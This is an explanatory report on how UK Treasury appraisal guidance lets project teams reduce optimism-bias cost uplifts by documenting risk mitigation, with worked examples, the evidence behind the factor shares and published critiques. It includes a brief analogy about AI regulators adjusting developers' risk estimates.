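# Reducing optimism-bias uplifts by documenting risk mitigation, and whether AI regulators could copy the rule

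## What is an optimism-bias uplift, and why might a project be allowed to reduce it?

An optimism-bias uplift is a percentage that UK government appraisers add to a project's estimated cost or duration because similar past projects exceeded their estimates. A team that expects an unusual bridge to cost £100 million may have to appraise it at £166 million, an uplift of 66%. The team can reduce the uplift by showing that it has dealt with particular causes of overrun, such as a poor survey of the ground.

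HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, sets the rule in *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraisal. Appraisal means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways of meeting a government objective. Departments and arm's length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) must follow the Green Book whenever they propose significant public spending. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, many English local authorities require it, and charities bidding for central government money may have to use it too.

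Ministers or other decision makers choose the objective. Appraisers then draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist and recommend the option that offers the best value for money. At the shortlist stage they mainly use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on as many of the effects on UK society as possible. If the bridge's benefits are worth £150 million, the uplift cuts its return for every pound of cost from £1.50, on the team's own estimate, to about 90p. A poor ratio does not automatically rule a project out, since HM Treasury also wants decision makers to weigh effects that nobody can price, but a sponsor would still much prefer to argue from the higher ratio.

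### Measuring optimism bias

HM Treasury defines optimism bias as the systematic tendency of appraisers to be over-optimistic about key assumptions, so that costs and durations come out too low and benefits too high. The formula for measuring it appears in Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), a study that the Treasury commissioned from an engineering consultancy:

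optimism bias (%) = 100 × (actual − estimated) ÷ estimated

Suppose a department estimated that a school would cost £20 million, and the outturn (the actual cost) was £25 million. The optimism bias is 100 × (25 − 20) ÷ 20, or 25 per cent. The calculation leaves out inflation and tax changes so that the percentage reflects errors in the estimate.

If 25 per cent is also the average for the department's earlier schools, an appraiser would multiply the estimate for the next school by 1.25. The Treasury wants public bodies to derive their uplifts from their own records in this way. A body without such records can use the generic percentages in the Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias. For capital costs, the starting figures range from 24 per cent for a standard building to 200 per cent for equipment and development projects, a category that includes new software.

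The formula measures the size of the gap but not its cause. A low estimate can be an honest mistake or a tactic, as Flyvbjerg and Budzier explained in their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which they wrote as expert advisers to the inquiry. They use "optimism bias" only for self-deception, where planners believe their own overoptimistic figures. When planners knowingly distort the figures so that their project wins approval and money ahead of its rivals, Flyvbjerg and Budzier call it strategic misrepresentation. They expect deliberate understatement to explain more of the error, and honest optimism less, as political and organisational pressure increases.

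The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, judged in *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) that the incentives for over-optimism in British government were "very strong" and the disincentives relatively weak. It pointed out that the people who approve a project have often left their posts by the time its problems emerge. The officials responsible for major defence projects, for example, typically moved on every two to three years. The penalties contractors faced for over-optimistic tenders were low compared with the profits they could make.

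An uplift based on past projects' overruns corrects for both honest optimism and deliberate underestimation, because both contributed to those overruns. The distinction matters when a team asks for a reduction. Honest optimists may change their minds when they see how similar projects turned out, but a team that deliberately underestimated at first to win approval has the same motive to exaggerate its risk mitigation.

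### From first outline to contract award

Appraisers present their work in a business case, the document decision makers use to decide whether to approve a spending proposal. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) describes it as mandatory for significant spending decisions. A project's business case normally goes through three versions.

In the strategic outline case, the team argues that something needs to change, sets objectives and narrows a long list of options to a "preferred way forward". It may have only a rough idea of the project at this point. In the outline business case, the team compares the shortlisted options in detail, chooses one, and outlines how it would buy, fund and manage the work. The full business case follows procurement, when suppliers have made their offers and the team can set out the actual commercial terms. The Northern Ireland Department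 of Finance's *Introduction to business cases* places this document before the contract is awarded, because its purpose is to support the decision to award the contract and commit the money.

Contract award is therefore the last good moment to find out that an estimate is too low. Until then, ministers can redesign or drop the project fairly cheaply, but afterwards anything the estimate missed becomes an overrun. The Treasury's generic figures follow this timetable. Each type of project has an upper bound, which is the starting uplift, and a lower bound, which the Treasury treats as the level to aim for by contract award if the team has managed its risks well.

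An allowance can shrink during a project simply because the team learns more. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which then oversaw major government projects, told project teams in its *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021) to present a cost as a range that narrows as the project develops. Early estimates should rely on analogy with other projects, and later ones on the detail of the design. The authority also cautioned that confidence in an estimate should depend on how far the team has defined the project, not on which approval stage the project has reached.

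### Inside and outside views

Psychologists call estimating from a project's own details the inside view. The team prices each component and adds an allowance for what might go wrong. Traditionally this allowance was a fixed contingency, often 10 per cent. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a study for the Department for Transport, criticises that amount as arbitrary.

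A more careful team keeps a risk register, a table in which experts, usually in a workshop, list events that could raise the cost, judge how likely each one is and how much it would add, and note what anyone is doing about it. A quantified risk assessment, or QRA, uses the register to estimate the extra cost. Suppose the register lists a 20 per cent chance that contaminated ground adds £10 million and a 50 per cent chance that moving water pipes adds £4 million. Multiplying each probability by its impact and adding the results gives an expected extra cost of £4 million.

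The expected figure does not show how much the cost could vary, so larger projects usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the project thousands of times, with each listed risk occurring or not at random. With only two independent risks, the chances can be worked out by hand. There is a 40 per cent chance that neither occurs, a 40 per cent chance of the pipes alone (£4 million), a 10 per cent chance of the ground alone (£10 million) and a 10 per cent chance of both (£14 million). An allowance of £4 million has an 80 per cent chance of being enough, so it is the P80. The P90, which has a 90 per cent chance of being enough, is £10 million. A P50 is an amount that the cost has an even chance of staying within.

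Flyvbjerg and Budzier stress that such figures rest on judgement, even though they look scientific, because teams rarely take the probabilities and impacts from hard data on past projects. The total also leaves out any risk that nobody thought of.

Reference class forecasting takes an "outside view" of a project by correcting its estimate with the overruns of similar completed projects. The forecaster collects these projects (20 or 30 are enough to begin with), records how far each one exceeded its estimate, and uses the spread of overruns to adjust the new estimate. No one has to foresee what will go wrong, because the past overruns already include the effects of whatever went wrong on those projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier cite Department for Transport guidance that based its uplifts on 46 rail projects. A planner who accepted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40 per cent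 to the estimate. The uplift rose to 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget and 68 per cent for a 90 per cent chance.

Two teams can therefore both report a P80 and mean different things, because one based it on its own list of risks and the other on the outcomes of other projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence of why this project is different. A team that asks to reduce its uplift is in effect claiming to have that evidence.

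### Arguments for and against reductions

A flat uplift ignores differences between projects. A team that has surveyed its site, fixed its requirements and hired a builder with a record of similar work would carry the same percentage as a team that had done none of this. Mott MacDonald made the same objection to the older idea of covering risk by raising the discount rate, the rate at which appraisers mark down future costs and benefits. The consultants called this "too generic" because risks vary from project to project. They also held that overruns come from a failure to identify and manage risks, so a team that manages them should need a smaller allowance.

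A fixed uplift can also penalise teams for reducing risk, because mitigation costs money. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million, and the team then spends £10 million on a measure that fully prevents a £30 million risk. If the uplift stayed at £66 million, the total would rise from £166 million to £176 million, and the project would look more expensive even though it had become safer. The Treasury instead subtracts the £30 million from the uplift, which brings the total down to £146 million.

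Another reason to reduce the uplift is to avoid double counting. Some of the projects in a reference class overran because they hit bad ground, so a team that adds a sum for bad ground through its QRA and then applies the full uplift counts that risk twice. The 2003 edition of the Green Book, which Flyvbjerg and Budzier quote, allowed a general uplift to stand in for risk early on and expected the need for it to fall as appraisers identified specific risks. This justifies removing only the overlap, because risks missing from the register still need an allowance. A department can also remove the overlap without letting teams assess themselves. Under the rail guidance in force in 2015, the Department for Transport did not require a QRA at the first three levels of project development and set uplifts of 66, 50 and 40 per cent. At the next two levels it required a QRA and cut the uplift to 18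 and then 6 per cent.

The main objection to letting projects earn a reduction is that the people who made the optimistic estimate also judge their own mitigation. If they underestimated the costs, they will probably overrate their precautions too. Flyvbjerg and Budzier note that at the planning stage nobody has tested whether the team can catch risks early or whether the contract will pass them to the builder. They regard assessments of mitigation as subjective and want them "viewed with suspicion" unless objective evidence supports them.

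Moran and Shreedhar (2024), behavioural researchers at the London School of Economics, go further in *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* and recommend ending the practice. They reason that such a deep-seated tendency will affect risk mitigation like everything else people do. Their evidence comes from HS2, the high-speed railway from London, where the estimate for the main civil construction work rose from about £5.8 billion to £10.7 billion by 2020. This increase of about 85 per cent exceeds even the highest generic uplift for civil engineering, 66 per cent, so the full uplift would not have covered it either. HS2 therefore supports larger uplifts at least as much as it supports ending reductions, and one railway cannot show whether documented mitigation works in general.

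To address the problem of self-assessment, HM Treasury requires "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation before any reduction in the uplift and says that someone independent should verify it. This helps, though Flyvbjerg and Budzier add that reviewers are experts, and experts are prone to optimism too.

Despite its name, the Treasury's upper bound is roughly the average overrun of past projects, measured from the outline business case. The Treasury's procedure starts at this average and lets planners reduce it, but has no matching step for raising it. In reference class forecasting, a planner can adjust the uplift in either direction, depending on whether the new project is more or less risky than the class. If careful teams earn reductions while careless ones keep the average, the uplifts across all projects will total less than the overruns they are meant to cover, unless projects in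 general have improved since those in the sample. Mott MacDonald believed that they had, and credited risk management and more diligent project definition, among other practices.

AI regulators could face a similar choice. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to estimate the risk that its powerful AI system will cause serious harm, and distrusts the answer because the developer may be overconfident or may want approval. The regulator could multiply the estimate by ten, so that a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 a year counts as 1 in 1,000. Developers would ask for a smaller multiplier in return for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They could borrow the Treasury's reasoning that a flat correction treats careful and careless firms alike and gives neither a reason to spend money on protection. The regulator would then have to decide how far to lower the multiplier, probably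 relying largely on evidence the developer had gathered.

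## How does the Green Book let appraisers reduce the uplift?

Appraisers who use the Treasury's generic uplifts follow five steps. They choose a project type, start with its upper-bound uplift, reduce that figure for the causes of overrun they have dealt with, apply the result to the estimate, and review it. These steps come from HM Treasury's *Optimism bias* (2003), a short supplement to the Green Book, which the Treasury reissued online in April 2013 as *Green Book supplementary guidance*. The main Green Book now describes a different calculation, in which a team subtracts the value of each risk it has prevented. The two methods can give very different answers for the same project.

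### Choosing a type and a starting figure

The generic figures cover the duration of the works as well as their capital cost.

| Project type | Capital cost: upper bound | Capital cost: lower bound | Duration: upper bound | Duration: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard building | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
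| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |

A sixth type, outsourcing, has bounds of 41 and 0 per cent, which apply to operating costs.

A building or civil engineering project counts as non-standard if it is innovative, has mostly unique characteristics, or is highly complex or difficult. HM Treasury classes offices, prisons and general hospitals as standard buildings and specialist hospitals as non-standard. Most new roads are standard civil engineering, while innovative railways and upgrades to existing railways are non-standard.

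When a project mixes types, appraisers treat equipment and outsourcing as separate projects, each with its own uplift. A hospital's new software would therefore start at 200 per cent, while the building would start at 51. Where standard and non-standard construction are physically inseparable, and the smaller part makes up more than 35 per cent of the project, appraisers take a weighted average of the two upper bounds. The Treasury's example is a building that is 30 per cent non-standard, which gives 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24% = 32.1%, although that building seems to fall short of the 35 per cent threshold.

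The choice of project type can affect the uplift more than any later mitigation. A hospital classed as a standard building starts with an uplift of 24 per cent. In the Treasury's worked example, a specialist hospital still has an uplift of 39 per cent after mitigation has reduced it substantially. Yet the Treasury asks for independent verification of the mitigation but not of the project type.

In the second step, appraisers take the upper bound for that type, however well prepared the team thinks it is. The Treasury warns that even this figure may be too low before the outline business case, the stage from which Mott MacDonald measured past overruns.

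### Scoring the mitigation

The third step is the reduction. The Treasury lists 21 contributory factors, or recorded causes of past overruns, which range from an inexperienced contractor to a stock market crash. For each project type it also gives every factor's share of the upper bound, using figures from Mott MacDonald's study. The appraiser then gives each factor a mitigation factor, a score from 0 (not dealt with at all) to 1 (fully dealt with), and calculates:

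remaining uplift = upper bound × (1 − sum of each factor's share × its mitigation factor)

If one factor accounts for 10 per cent of a 51 per cent uplift, a team that deals with it fully reduces the uplift by 5.1 percentage points, and a team that scores 0.5 for mitigating it gets half that reduction.

The Treasury defines only the two ends of this scale. Anything in between is "partial mitigation", and the Treasury does not describe what would earn 0.3 rather than 0.7. It also does not state whether a score should reflect work the team has finished or work it has planned.

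### The hospital example

HM Treasury works through the calculation for a specialist hospital with an estimated capital cost of £100 million. With no mitigation, the upper-bound uplift of 51 per cent brings the total to £151 million. The project team claims credit for mitigating five factors. In the table below, each reduction in pounds is the share removed multiplied by the original £51 million uplift.

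| Contributory factor | Share of uplift | Mitigation factor | Share removed | Reduction | Cost of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | £2.55m | £0 |
| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | 3% | £1.53m | £140,000 |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% | £4.69m | £700,000 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6% | £3.06m | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | £0.51m | £40,000 |
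| Total | 38% | | 24.2% | £12.34m | £890,000 |

The team deals with contractor capabilities by considering only firms that have already delivered this type of project, which costs nothing. It deals with design complexity by reusing a design that recently worked on a similar building and appointing key people who produced it. The team has already researched current and future demand, so project intelligence needs only a review of that research.

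The health trust has owned the site for at least 20 years and investigated it thoroughly within the last five. The team therefore plans only an inspection, a study of existing records and a limited ground investigation. The business case follows Treasury best practice but still lacks detail, so it scores 0.4.

These scores reduce the uplift by 24.2 per cent, from 51 per cent to about 39 per cent (51 × (1 − 0.242)). The hospital's adjusted cost falls to £139 million. With the £0.89 million spent on mitigation, the total is just under £140 million, about £11 million less than if the team had done nothing.

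The 24 per cent is a share of the 51 per cent uplift, not a number of percentage points. An appraiser who mistakenly subtracted 24 points from 51 would leave an uplift of 27 per cent and understate the hospital's cost by about £12 million.

The example generously gives three factors full marks before the work on them is finished: the trust has not yet hired a contractor, the site checks have not been done, and the demand research still needs review. A stricter appraiser might halve those three scores until the work was complete, which would add about £3 million back to the cost. The business case score matters even more, because that factor has the largest share. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the cost by another £4.7 million, and the Treasury gives appraisers little guidance on choosing between the two scores.

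The same five measures also reduce the allowance for delay. The team expects the works to take 28 months, and the 39 per cent upper-bound uplift for duration raises this to about 39 months. The factors have slightly different shares for duration, so the measures remove 23.8 per cent of this uplift. That leaves an uplift of 29.7 per cent and an expected duration of about 36 months.

### How far the uplift can fall

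The Treasury then imagines the same hospital at contract award, where the team would ideally have reached the lower bound of 4 per cent. The adjusted cost would be £104 million plus the cost of mitigation, or £111 million if mitigation cost £7 million. The Treasury wants teams to reach the lower bound only if mitigation costs less than managing the risks that would otherwise remain.

To move from 51 per cent to 4, a team has to remove about 92 per cent of the uplift. This is hard because the Treasury attributes 27 per cent of the uplift for non-standard buildings to external influences, made up of economic changes (13), new laws and regulations (7), technology (5) and unspecified causes (2). A team with full credit for everything else and none for external influences would still have an uplift of about 14 per cent. It could reach 4 per cent only by claiming to have dealt with most of the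 effect of events such as a fall in demand or a change in required standards. A team can prepare for these events, for example by allowing for likely new standards in its design, but it has little power to prevent them.

The formula also sets no minimum uplift, so an appraiser who wants one has to impose it. The shares for a non-standard building add up to about 100 per cent, so a team that claimed to have fully mitigated every factor would remove the whole uplift. The hospital estimate would return to the team's original £100 million, below the £104 million that the lower bound implies. The Treasury does not rule this out, and notes that projects can achieve values below the lower bound.

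### Applying and checking the result

In the fourth step, the appraiser multiplies the present value of the capital costs (their value after marking down future spending) by the remaining uplift and adds the result to the project's total cost. The Treasury calls the sum the base case, which is the best estimate of what the proposal will cost, including an allowance for risk and optimism.

Because the uplift is uncertain, the Treasury asks appraisers to test other values and, where appropriate, to show the switching value, the uplift at which the decision would probably change. Suppose the hospital's benefits are worth £145 million. They exceed the cost at an uplift of 39 per cent but not at 51 per cent, and the switching value is about 44 per cent. Decision makers can see that the case for the hospital depends on whether they believe the mitigation scores.

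Appraisers also need to test operating costs and benefits in this way if they have no data of their own. Mott MacDonald could not find enough evidence to recommend bounds for benefits, or for operating costs except in outsourcing. A team therefore cannot use the table of factors to calculate a reduction for, say, an overestimate of how many patients the hospital will treat.

The main safeguard is in the fifth step, the review, which calls for tangible evidence and an independent check. The review is listed last, but it logically has to happen before the reduction in the third step can count. The wording is firmer about the evidence, which "must" exist, than about the check, which "should" take place. The Treasury does not define tangible evidence or set a standard of proof for a score of 1.

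The Treasury suggests carrying out the check through a Gateway review, in which people from outside the project team examine a project at a key decision point. Gateway reviews are still available, and in August 2026 the government updated the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority's *Risk potential assessment form*, which teams have used since 2011 to start them.

If the uplift remains high, decision makers should withhold approval or attach conditions, such as more research, costing or risk management. The Treasury accepts that the uplift may be high in a strategic outline case, but would not normally accept this in a full business case. It does not specify what percentage counts as high.

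This rule stops a poorly prepared project from going ahead merely because its benefits exceed even the inflated cost. But a team that cannot show a low uplift by the full business case may lose its project, so it has a strong reason both to mitigate risks and to score its mitigation generously. The rule therefore depends heavily on the independent check.

### Subtracting risks in pounds

Under the February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's Green Book, practitioners should estimate a project's specific risks in more detail as the appraisal develops. They may then pay to prevent, reduce, transfer or avoid those risks, provided this costs less than the risks themselves. They should then reduce the uplift "in proportion to the level of risk prevented". The edition's description of this reduction doesn't mention contributory factors, shares or scores.

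That phrase could be read in several ways. A team that had prevented half of the risk on its register might think it could halve its uplift, for example. HM Treasury's June 2026 examples, which it describes as illustrative only, suggest a simpler reading. They include Option Spruce, a £100 million non-standard civil engineering project whose uplift therefore starts at 66 per cent, or £66 million.

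Preventing a £30 million risk cuts the uplift to £36 million, while the £10 million preventive measure raises the investment cost to £110 million. The total falls from £166 million to £146 million. The example gives no probability for the risk, so the team gets credit for the full £30 million however unlikely the risk was.

The same measure would give a very different result under the older formula. Suppose the £30 million risk is bad ground. The Treasury's list covers this mainly under site characteristics and poor project intelligence, which includes insufficient ground investigation. For non-standard civil engineering, these factors account for 5 and 9 per cent of the uplift respectively. Even with full credit for mitigating both, the team could remove only 14 per cent of £66 million, or about £9.2 million. The uplift would be £56.8 million and the total £166.8 million, slightly more than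 before the team acted.

The gap arises because the two methods value risks differently. Under the older formula, the possible reduction depends on how much each cause contributed to past overruns, and the team's judgement affects only the score. The formula can therefore undervalue a measure against a risk that is unusually large on one project. With subtraction, the team also estimates how much the risk would have cost. A team that overstates a risk and then prevents it gets a larger reduction, so a reviewer has to check the original estimate as well as the preventive measure.

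Subtraction also has no upper limit, whereas the shares in the older formula limit the reduction to about 100 per cent of the uplift. If the Spruce team prevented three separate £30 million risks, it would subtract £90 million, which is £24 million more than the whole uplift. An appraiser would presumably stop at zero, but the reductions for known risks would still have removed the entire allowance, including the part meant for unforeseen problems.

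The previous edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), already used the newer method of subtracting the values of identified risks to calculate the remaining uplift. The same annex told appraisers to review the contributory factors and reduce the uplift in proportion to the mitigation measures they had taken. It also cautioned that the relationship between identified risks and the uplift was not "mechanistic" and called for judgement. The 2026 edition keeps the subtraction but drops that caution and the instruction to review contributory factors.

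### From uplift to contingency

A project's contingency is an allowance for the risks that remain. In the 2026 edition, HM Treasury defines it as the uplift that the team has not removed plus the value of any remaining risk that the team has not prevented. Contingency appears in the financial case, the part of the business case that covers the effect on public budgets. Spruce has no other identified risks, so its contingency is the remaining £36 million of uplift. The £10 million for the preventive measure goes into core costs because the team will spend it whatever happens.

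The project team does not normally receive the contingency. The government insures itself, so the organisation that approves the project uses the figure to estimate its potential liabilities and the reserves it may need. An earned reduction therefore affects this estimate as well as the comparison of costs and benefits. If the Spruce team has overrated its preventive measure, the approving organisation may hold £30 million too little in reserve.

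The 2026 definition has a difficulty that doesn't arise in the Spruce example, which has only one risk. Suppose the team had also identified, but not prevented, a second risk with an expected cost of £10 million. Under the 2022 rule, identifying a risk was enough to take it out of the uplift, so the uplift would fall by £30 million for the first risk and £10 million for the second, to £26 million. The team would then add back £10 million for the second risk, which it still faced, bringing the contingency to £36 million.

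Under the 2026 definition, appraisers can deduct only prevented risks from the uplift, so the uplift would stay at £36 million and the second risk would raise the contingency to £46 million. Read literally, the new definition brings back the double counting that reductions are meant to avoid. It also penalises disclosure, because a team that left the second risk off its register would report a contingency £10 million lower than a team that included it.

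### The guidance now in force

The 2013 supplement appears to remain in force. HM Treasury cited it in the June 2026 example as the source of the 66 per cent upper bound. In a progress report from the same month, *Green Book Review 2025: One year on* (2026), HM Treasury promised to keep the wider collection of appraisal guidance under "active review". The change log on the web page that has hosted HM Treasury's *The Green Book* since 2013 records one later revision, on 28 October 2026, which concerned discounting. The log covers the main guidance, so a change to the supplement alone might not appear in it, but there is no sign of a replacement.

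The supplement's survival matters because it still requires someone to independently verify the evidence of mitigation before appraisers make any reduction. The Green Book itself included this requirement in 2022, but the passages on optimism bias and contingency in the 2026 edition no longer mention it. The omission may be a by-product of editing, since the Treasury cut the book's length by more than 40 per cent.

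However, the 2026 edition refers appraisers to the supplement for generic percentages, which they need only if their organisation lacks data on its own past projects. A department that has calculated its own uplifts could follow the main book's optimism-bias passage, subtract the risks it believes it has prevented, and never see the supplement's instruction to have someone else check.

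## Where do the sizes of the reductions come from?

The factor shares and lower bounds come from Mott MacDonald's 2002 study. The consultants measured how far past projects had overrun and collected opinions on the causes. They did not compare projects that had dealt with a given cause against similar projects that had not. The size of each reduction therefore depends on the assumption that removing a cause removes its share of the overrun.

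### Dividing each overrun among its causes

The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects and Mott MacDonald added 20, aiming for projects worth over £40 million in 2001 prices. The researchers found enough information on only 50 of the 80. Departments had procured 39 of these 50 conventionally. The other 11 came under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) or similar arrangements, in which a private company finances and builds an asset and the public body pays to use it, normally over 10 to 40 years.

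For each project, the researchers recorded planned and actual costs and dates. They then divided the cost overrun among the contributory factors, based on what interviewees told them, and did the same separately for delays. If a hospital went over budget, for example, they might attribute 70 per cent of the overrun to an inadequate business case and 30 per cent to disputes with the contractor.

The consultants used these divisions to work out how much overrun each cause had produced, then averaged the results for each type of project. Projects with large overruns therefore count for more. Suppose one project overran by 100 per cent, entirely because of its business case, and another by 10 per cent, entirely because of disputes. The business case would account for 91 per cent of the average overrun, although it caused only one of the two overruns.

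Mott MacDonald warned that the shares depended on each interviewee's interpretation of what had gone wrong. To reduce this problem, it gave its researchers guidance on what each factor meant, but it still concluded that the shares involved "a large degree of best judgement". Interviewees also had little to check their memories against, because most of the projects had poor records and no review after completion.

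The averages leave out projects that came in below their estimates, since those projects had no overrun to divide. This discards useful evidence about mitigation. If ten projects had equally vague requirements and five of them overran, interviewees on those five might blame the requirements. The shares would not reflect the other five, which had the same weakness but came in under budget.

### From recorded to published shares

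The shares that appraisers use differ from the ones Mott MacDonald recorded. For the capital cost of non-standard buildings, the consultancy recorded 35 per cent for an inadequate business case but published 23 per cent. Innovation went from less than 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and poor project intelligence from less than 1 per cent to 6 per cent. The consultancy said it had adjusted its results for recent trends and knew from other work of causes that barely appeared in the sample, but it did not show how it arrived at the new numbers.

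In the Treasury's hospital example, the changes happen to cancel out, and the total reduction is about 24 per cent either way. But a team with full marks for its business case would get a reduction of £17.9 million on a £100 million hospital with the recorded share, and £11.7 million with the published one.

The evidence is thinnest for equipment and development, the category that includes new software. The sample contained only one conventionally procured project in this category, a ship lift at Faslane. Its cost overrun had four recorded causes: an inadequate business case (58 per cent), environmental impact (19), late involvement of the contractor in the design (12) and a complex contract (11). The published version omits environmental impact, reduces the business case to 18 per cent, and assigns 68 per cent of the uplift to eight causes that had no recorded share. The consultants were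 probably right that software projects go wrong in different ways from ship lifts, but most of the reduction a software team can earn is based on the consultants' general experience, and none of it on measured overruns in software projects.

### The lower bounds

Mott MacDonald set the lower bounds by allowing for improvements in practice over the 20 years it had reviewed and for procurement methods introduced in the previous five years. It did not publish a calculation showing how it got from those improvements to figures such as the 4 per cent lower bound for non-standard buildings.

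Some evidence suggested that projects had improved. The consultants compared their results with departments' annual returns to the Treasury's procurement unit, in which the average cost overrun fell from 37.6 per cent in 1990–91 to 12 per cent in 1994–95. The returns covered much smaller projects, worth £10.9 million on average, and did not examine causes in the same depth, so they cannot show which changes in practice produced the fall. University of Bath researchers found a median increase of only 1 per cent over the budget set just before tender, although many of those budgets included an allowance for risk.

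In the consultants' own sample, projects overran by an average of 38 per cent measured from the strategic or outline business case, and 21 per cent measured from contract award. That is a fall of a little under half, whereas going from an upper bound to a lower bound removes more than 90 per cent of the uplift. The 21 per cent average includes badly run projects, so it does not prove that a good team cannot keep its overrun to 4 per cent, but it does suggest that few projects in the sample came close.

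The results that most resemble the lower bounds are those for privately financed projects.

| Project type | Lower bound for capital cost | Recorded overrun on privately financed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 2% | 2% (three projects in sample) |
| Standard civil engineering | 3% | 0% (four projects in sample) |
| Non-standard building | 4% | No projects in sample |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6% | No projects in sample |
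| Equipment and development | 10% | No information on capital cost |

The resemblance only weakly supports the lower bounds because Mott MacDonald measured the privately financed projects from the full business case. By then, teams had settled many of the uncertainties that conventional projects still faced at the earlier stage from which they were measured.

The figures also count only the extra capital payments the public client had to make, as a percentage of the contract price. If a company agreed to build a hospital for £50 million and spent £60 million, the client's recorded overrun could be zero. The company would have charged for taking on that risk, so the client may have paid for some of the overrun in advance. A low figure shows that the contract protected the client from later increases, but the hospital may still have cost more to build than expected.

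### The 2005 critique

Allyson Pollock, David Price and Stewart Player, researchers at University College London, criticised the comparison between private and conventional projects in a 2005 report for the trade union Unison. The Treasury had cited five studies as evidence that conventional projects were more prone to overrun. Only one of the five, Mott MacDonald's, compared the two kinds of procurement, according to Public Finance's *PFI projects are not better value for money, report finds* (2005). The researchers argued that the uplifts, which added 2 to 24 per cent to the estimated cost of a conventional building, usually led departments to choose private finance.

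Their objections to the sample appear in Root's *The Private Finance Initiative*, a favourable review of the report. The consultants had compared 11 privately financed schemes, out of more than 500 that the government had signed, with 39 conventional ones. The conventional group had too many unusual projects and included some from much earlier periods, while the private group left out the best-known failures of private finance. The different baselines biased the comparison further, because conventional projects had more time to exceed their estimates.

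The project list in the 2002 study supports much of this. Of the 39 conventional projects, 20 were non-standard construction, including the British Library, the Thames Barrier and the Jubilee Line Extension, while none of the 11 privately financed projects was non-standard. Root conceded that some readers would distrust a report from a union with a stake in the matter, but pointed out that Mott MacDonald sold technical advice on private finance deals. Anyone can check the number of projects and the baselines, which neither interest affects.

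Public Finance quoted no reply from the Treasury. Mott MacDonald had acknowledged in 2002 that its sample was small and its baselines differed, and it considered the low figures for private finance unsurprising for that reason. It also credited private finance with giving risks to whoever could best manage them and forcing clients to define what they wanted. Both explanations are plausible, but 11 projects measured from a later baseline cannot show how much of the difference each explains.

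The critics focused on the choice between public and private finance, so their argument barely affects the factor shares. It does weaken the lower bounds, because the consultants counted the spread of private finance as one of the improvements that had reduced overruns.

### From causes to cures

Even if the shares were accurate, they would not show how much a team gains by treating a cause, because they describe what happened on projects where something went wrong. The gain depends on what would have happened on those projects with the treatment in place, and interviewees could only guess at that.

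One difficulty is that causes interact. Mott MacDonald suggested that disputes with contractors, one of the largest causes it recorded, might result from inadequate specifications, which lead to changes and then to claims. If so, writing a clear specification would also prevent some disputes, and the share for the business case would understate the benefit. Adding a procedure for settling disputes while leaving the specification vague would probably help less than the share for disputes implies.

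The error can be large when an overrun has two causes. Suppose a project lost £10 million because its ground survey was poor and its contract left ground risk with the client, and fixing either problem would have prevented the loss. An interviewee might reasonably assign £5 million to each cause, but fixing just one would have saved the full £10 million. Now suppose another project lost £10 million because late funding and a planning appeal each held it up for the same six months. The interviewee might again split the loss equally, but fixing just one cause would have saved nothing, because the other would still have delayed the work.

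Another difficulty is that past projects managed their risks too. Mott MacDonald described the upper bound as the overrun to expect "without effective risk management". Yet that bound reflects the average overrun of past projects, and the consultants believed that teams in the sample had effectively managed any risk that did not affect costs, though some of those teams may have just been lucky. The consultants also suggested active mitigation as one reason why larger projects had not overrun by a higher percentage than smaller ones.

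This affects how much credit a team deserves for ordinary good practice. Suppose bad ground adds £8 million to the cost of a typical project that skips a site survey and £2 million to one that does a survey, and half of past projects did one. Bad ground then added £5 million to the average overrun. A new team that surveys its site should still expect bad ground to add £2 million, which is £3 million better than average. Under the Treasury's formula, a score of 1 for mitigation would remove the whole £5 million. If all past projects had done the survey, the average would already be £2 million, and a team that did the same would deserve no reduction.

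Scores should therefore measure how much better a team has dealt with each cause than the average past project did. Appraisers cannot calculate this from the Treasury's table, because Mott MacDonald did not publish how thoroughly the projects in its sample had dealt with each cause.

### Lower risk and lower bias

A project can be risky without its estimate being biased. Suppose a tunnel will cost £100 million if all goes well, but has a one in five chance of flooding, which would add £30 million. The expected cost is £106 million, and a team that submits that figure has an unbiased estimate even if it has done nothing to prevent flooding. If the team submits £100 million instead, its estimate is £6 million too low. It can correct the error by preventing the flood, which lowers the expected cost, or by raising the estimate, which leaves the risk unchanged.

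Mott MacDonald took low optimism bias as a sign of well-managed risks, but a team could also achieve a low figure by submitting a generous estimate. The consultants also found several cases in which sponsors had set their cost estimates at the figure they needed for approval. Site investigation and contractor vetting would not prevent the resulting overruns. The list of contributory factors has no entry for a deliberately low estimate, so interviewees had to put these overruns under another heading, such as an inadequate business case. A later team could earn a reduction for improving its business case while still submitting an estimate chosen to win approval.

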